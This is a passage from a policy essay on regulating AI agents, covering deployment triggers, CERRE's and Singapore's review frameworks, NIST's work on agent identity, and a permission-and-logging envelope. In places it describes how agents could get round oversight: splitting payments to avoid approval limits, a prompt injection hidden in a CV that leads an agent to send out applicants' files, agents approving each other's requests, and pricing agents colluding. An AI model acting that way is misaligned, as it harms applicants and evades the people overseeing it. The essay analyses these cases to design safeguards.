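The model trigger rarely applies, because none of these events involves training. A released version is easy to date, and the company that releases it is responsible for it. But a vendor could sell a single version that downloads new tools and instructions for years, and the agent's memory can gradually change without a release.

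If each instance counted as a new deployment, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day with 50 subagents each would need 500,000 assessments a day, not counting the orchestrators. Even at one minute per assessment, that would occupy more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. Most of them would be assessing identical copies, while the discovered tool would need no assessment. The company could assess one copy for all the others, but the trigger would then depend on what the copy contains, as it does with versions and envelopes.

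An exit from the envelope is the only trigger that both covers the discovered tool and responds directly to memory drift. It follows the evidence closely, but an exit can be hard to detect. Software can identify an unlisted tool immediately, whereas memory drift shows only in the results, perhaps after several vacancies. The hiring agent leaves its own envelope when it publishes another agent, but the published agent has no envelope to leave, so the existing rules on first supply have to cover it.

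Consequential actions are a good place to stop an agent before it does harm, but a poor reason for a new assessment, because an agent can repeat the same action, such as sending a rejection email, many times without doing anything new. Any spending limit also has to apply to the total, because an agent that needs approval for payments above €10,000 could otherwise avoid it by making twenty payments of €600.

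A grant of authority happens at a definite moment, and software can record or refuse it. If each subagent needed three credentials, the company above would issue 1.5 million a day. Software could check that many automatically, but a conformity assessment for each one would not be feasible. Actions and grants therefore work better as checkpoints than as new deployments.

### An inventory of what the agent can do

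An envelope rule needs a written description of the envelope. The inventory of external actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend could provide much of it. They suggest arranging the inventory as a four-level tree. For a hiring agent, the levels might be recruitment, shortlisting, the decision to reject an applicant, and the rejection of applicant 112 on a particular afternoon. Each action inherits the legal rules and risk rating of the levels above it, so the vendor doesn't have to classify every email by hand. The program uses current information to set how much human oversight the action needs. In their example, a credit score close to the decision threshold calls for closer oversight.

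They would combine the inventory with saved versions of the agent's tools, memory and limits. If an applicant complained about a rejection, the vendor could look up what kind of action the rejection was and what state the agent was in at the time. The vendor can write the inventory before supplying the agent and compare every logged action with it afterwards. Because the inventory lists effects on the outside world, a vendor cannot avoid it by rebuilding the agent with different software.

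The inventory is hardest to complete for the most flexible agents, such as those that control an entire computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. "Uses a browser" is a single entry, but with a browser an agent can buy a flight or file a tax return, and clicking "Continue" may accept a contract. The vendor could block every website it has not classified, but the agent would lose much of the flexibility that customers pay for.

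Subagents make it harder to list the people affected. Nannini and colleagues point out that an orchestrator's impact assessment may omit people whom only a subagent affects. They add that ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard for such assessments, has no method for including these people. If a subagent checks references by emailing an applicant's former manager, that manager may not appear in any assessment.

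### Thresholds and periodic reviews

CERRE's proposal is the closest to existing law. Routine updates would normally need no new assessment, and a periodic review would check whether many small changes had added up to a substantial one. CERRE also reduces the Blue Guide's test to a rule of thumb and adds the condition that a change is substantial only if it requires new protective measures. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, contains a similar definition.

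The condition about protective measures would limit the number of assessments. Adding a tool that converts salaries into euros requires no new safeguards, while adding video analysis probably requires new bias tests and a recruiter who knows how to check the results. Vendors would have less reason to postpone improvements, and the European Commission could adopt most of this approach in guidelines without changing the AI Act. A substantial modification can also reduce a vendor's duties. CERRE notes that it may take a system out of the high-risk class, as might happen if the vendor removed the ranking function and kept only the scheduler.

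The main problem is that an agent can drift in the first week after a quarterly review, and a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day completes about 900,000 before the next one. A general office agent also usually has no original assessment to compare it with. CERRE recognises this gap and asks the AI Office to address it, but does not propose a substitute. For agents, thresholds and periodic reviews need to be supplemented with some continuous check between reviews.

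### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched guidance specifically for agents on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

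IMDA's revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to decide in advance which events will trigger a review, but it does not define when an agent becomes new. These events can include model updates, modified tools, business changes, drops in performance and new legal requirements. The depth of the review depends on the risk. Refining a prompt may need only a light check, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full review. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

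IMDA also recommends human approval before certain actions, including irreversible ones, such as payments, and unusual ones, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's work. In one of its case studies, the automation company Dayos applied this to its own IT helpdesk by scoring each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. In another case study, X0PA, which sells AI recruitment agents, requires human approval for shortlisting and final selection.

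The framework is useful because it covers every agent a company deploys, including the many that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk. A company can start using it without waiting for a regulator, and graded reviews cost less than treating every change alike. A review can also start when the software has not changed, for example when a retailer that used to hire shop assistants begins to hire security guards.

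But the same company chooses the triggers, grades each change and checks the result. A company in a hurry could describe a new instruction as a prompt refinement even if it tells the agent to judge applicants' personalities. That instruction should count as critical under the framework because it affects hiring decisions, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that grade. The case studies are not strong evidence that the approach works, since they mostly describe the companies' controls and give little information on how often the agents failed.

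### Identifiers and delegated authority

An identifier shows which agent acted, while a credential shows what it may do. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) reports that agents are exposing gaps between identity and authority. Identity organisations such as FIDO, which develops login standards, are responding with ways to verify agents and obtain human approval.

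IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity and issuing all identities from one central system. Each identity should be traceable to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Credentials should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and generally not be transferable. As a rule of thumb, an agent should not have more authority than the person who authorised it.

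In the hiring example, suppose the manager may read the files of all 200 applicants and send invitations. The manager gives the orchestrator a credential for both tasks that expires at 6 pm. The orchestrator may not pass this credential on, so it asks the company's central system for three new ones. These let the subagents read 67, 67 and 66 files for twenty minutes but not send anything. If A stands for the set of things that each may do, the rule is:

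A(subagent) ⊆ A(orchestrator) ⊆ A(manager)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. However many subagents there are, none has a permission that the manager lacks, so splitting a task cannot create new authority. The rule does not prevent dangerous combinations of permissions that the manager may already have, such as reading confidential files and emailing outsiders.

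Credentials can be narrower still. Nannini and colleagues favour issuing a credential only for the specific action the agent is about to perform. In another of IMDA's case studies, the company Terminal 3 gives its payroll agent a new credential for each monthly cycle. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use and sets a ceiling on the combined bank transfer. A ceiling on the total also solves the problem of an agent that makes many small payments.

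IMDA acknowledges that existing systems typically have fixed permissions and assume a single user. These systems do not work well for agents that start many subagents or act for several people with different rights.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes applying existing identity standards to agents inside companies. One candidate is OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

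Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. A permanent identity makes it easier to follow a gradual change in behaviour. A temporary one limits the damage if someone steals it, but the company with 10,000 tasks a day would create 500,000 temporary identities daily for its subagents alone. The company could combine the two by giving each subagent a temporary credential that also names the permanent agent and version it came from.

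They also ask how to decide whether a user may see information that an agent has combined from several sources. For example, an employee may be entitled to see a department's total pay before and after a colleague joined. An agent with permission to read both totals would still reveal the colleague's salary by subtracting one from the other.

This work has not yet produced a standard. The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) still describes a "potential" project and asks for comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.) In a post based on the responses, NIST said that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades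 and urged companies to build on existing standards.

Delegated credentials would meet most of the requirements for a good boundary. The agent needs the credential before it acts, and the record can lead back to whoever authorised it. The chain of authorisation has to end with a person or an organisation. SpruceID, an identity company, suggested in its comments to NIST that an agent that needs more authority should send a request to a human or to another authorised agent. If two agents can approve each other's requests, the log may contain an approval for every action even though no person decided to allow any of them.

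Valid credentials also do not stop an agent from misusing the authority it already has. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV to email the other CVs to an outside address. If the agent may read files and send emails, every permission check succeeds. Security researchers call the agent a confused deputy, because someone without authority has tricked it into using its own. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues that found current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm within their permissions. The company could restrict the agent to approved email addresses, but that would not stop a hidden instruction to rank the applicant first.

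### An envelope with permissions and logs

An envelope rule establishes when the safety evidence has stopped applying, and permission checks can stop an action before it does harm. The two can work together if only an exit from the envelope counts as a new deployment. For the hiring agent, the process would look like this:

1. Before supply, the vendor tests the agent and writes down the envelope, including its tools, actions, subagents, memory and range of results.
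2. During each task, the program gives every subagent a temporary credential and blocks anything that it can recognise as outside the envelope.
3. For some actions inside the envelope, such as rejecting an applicant, the program first asks a recruiter for approval.
4. The program logs each action with the agent's identifier, the version of its tools and memory, and the person who authorised it.
5. The vendor regularly compares the logs and new test results with the envelope. If the agent has left it, the vendor suspends the affected work and reassesses that part of the agent.

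Under this process, copied subagents would start without a new assessment, but the discovered scoring service and the subagent on an untested model would stay blocked until the vendor assessed them. The vendor would still discover memory drift only after the drift had affected some rankings, but it would know which version of the memory to examine and which applicants to reconsider.

Software would do most of the checking. If 10,000 daily tasks included 20,000 consequential actions and a person spent 30 seconds checking each action, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers. If the software sent only the riskiest 1% to a person, checking those 200 actions for three minutes each would take ten hours of work a day.

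Longer reviews help because people tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who rejects one request in a thousand may be overseeing an excellent agent or approving requests without reading them. The company could find out which by occasionally inserting a request that a careful reviewer would reject.

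While an approval is pending, Nannini and colleagues suggest holding only the steps that depend on it. The agent could book interviews with the strongest applicants while a recruiter considers the rejections. If no reviewer is available, or if the company has no policy for a new kind of action, IMDA suggests refusing the action by default.

The vendor would be responsible for the envelope and the software that enforces it, while the employer would be responsible for the authority it grants and the actions it approves. If the employer switched off a block, the log would record who did it. Switching off the block might also count as a substantial modification, which would make the employer the agent's provider.

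The AI Act's rules on substantial modification, logging and human oversight already contain most of these elements for high-risk systems. The Act does not require a written envelope for an ordinary office agent or personal assistant. Without one, nobody can tell when such an agent has gone beyond what its vendor tested. Legislators could require a shorter envelope for these agents, covering their tools, the actions they can take and the uses the vendor excludes, and business customers could ask for one in their contracts.

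### Harm that would remain

An agent can do harm without leaving its envelope. Suppose the vendor's tests found one wrongly rejected applicant in every 1,000 tasks, and the vendor accepted that rate. At 10,000 tasks a day, the agent would wrongly deny ten applicants an interview each day. None of these errors would be a new deployment, because the agent would be working as assessed. A reassessment would only confirm the known rate. Those applicants need a way to challenge the decision, and the vendor needs a reason to make the agent more accurate.

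The original tests may also have missed a problem. If the vendor never tested how the agent treats applicants with foreign degrees, it has no limit that the agent would breach by always ranking them last. Permission checks would not catch this either, because the agent is allowed to rank every applicant.

Vendors of hiring systems also have a reason to draw the envelope too broadly, because a broad one means fewer reassessments, and no outsider has to approve it. One safeguard would be to make them publish how much testing supports each part of the envelope. A buyer could then see, for example, that a vendor allows 30 tools in any order but has tested only 500 of the 27,000 possible sequences of three calls. An independent inspector would be a stronger but more expensive safeguard.

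Interactions between agents with different owners are probably the largest gap. In IMDA's example, pricing agents at competing companies could observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Each agent could stay within its envelope, hold valid credentials and keep a complete log of its own actions. Similarly, a job applicant's agent could submit twenty versions of a CV to learn which one the employer's agent ranks highest.

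Existing proposals mostly avoid this problem. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources in the first phase of their project. By default, the drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, lets outside vendors' agents work only within those vendors' own software. Such restrictions can work inside one company, but an agent that hires or shops has to deal with agents from unfamiliar sources. If the two agents in an exchange recorded the same reference number for it, an investigator could at least match their owners' logs, though someone would still need the legal power to demand both.
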